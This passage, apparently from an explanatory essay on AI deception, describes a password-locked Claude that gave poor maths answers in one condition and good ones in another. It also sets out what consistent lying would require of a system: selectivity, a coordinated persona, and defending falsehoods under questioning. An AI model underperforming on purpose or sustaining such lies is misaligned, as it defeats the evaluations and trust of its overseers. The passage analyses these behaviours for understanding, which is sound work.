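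Training can make errors selective as well. The password-locked Claude gave poor answers to maths problems in one condition and good answers in another. But it had no information about any purpose its poor answers might serve, and it often identified them as wrong when asked. To keep up a consistent lie, a system would have to combine that selectivity with the coordination of a persona and defend its falsehoods under questioning.
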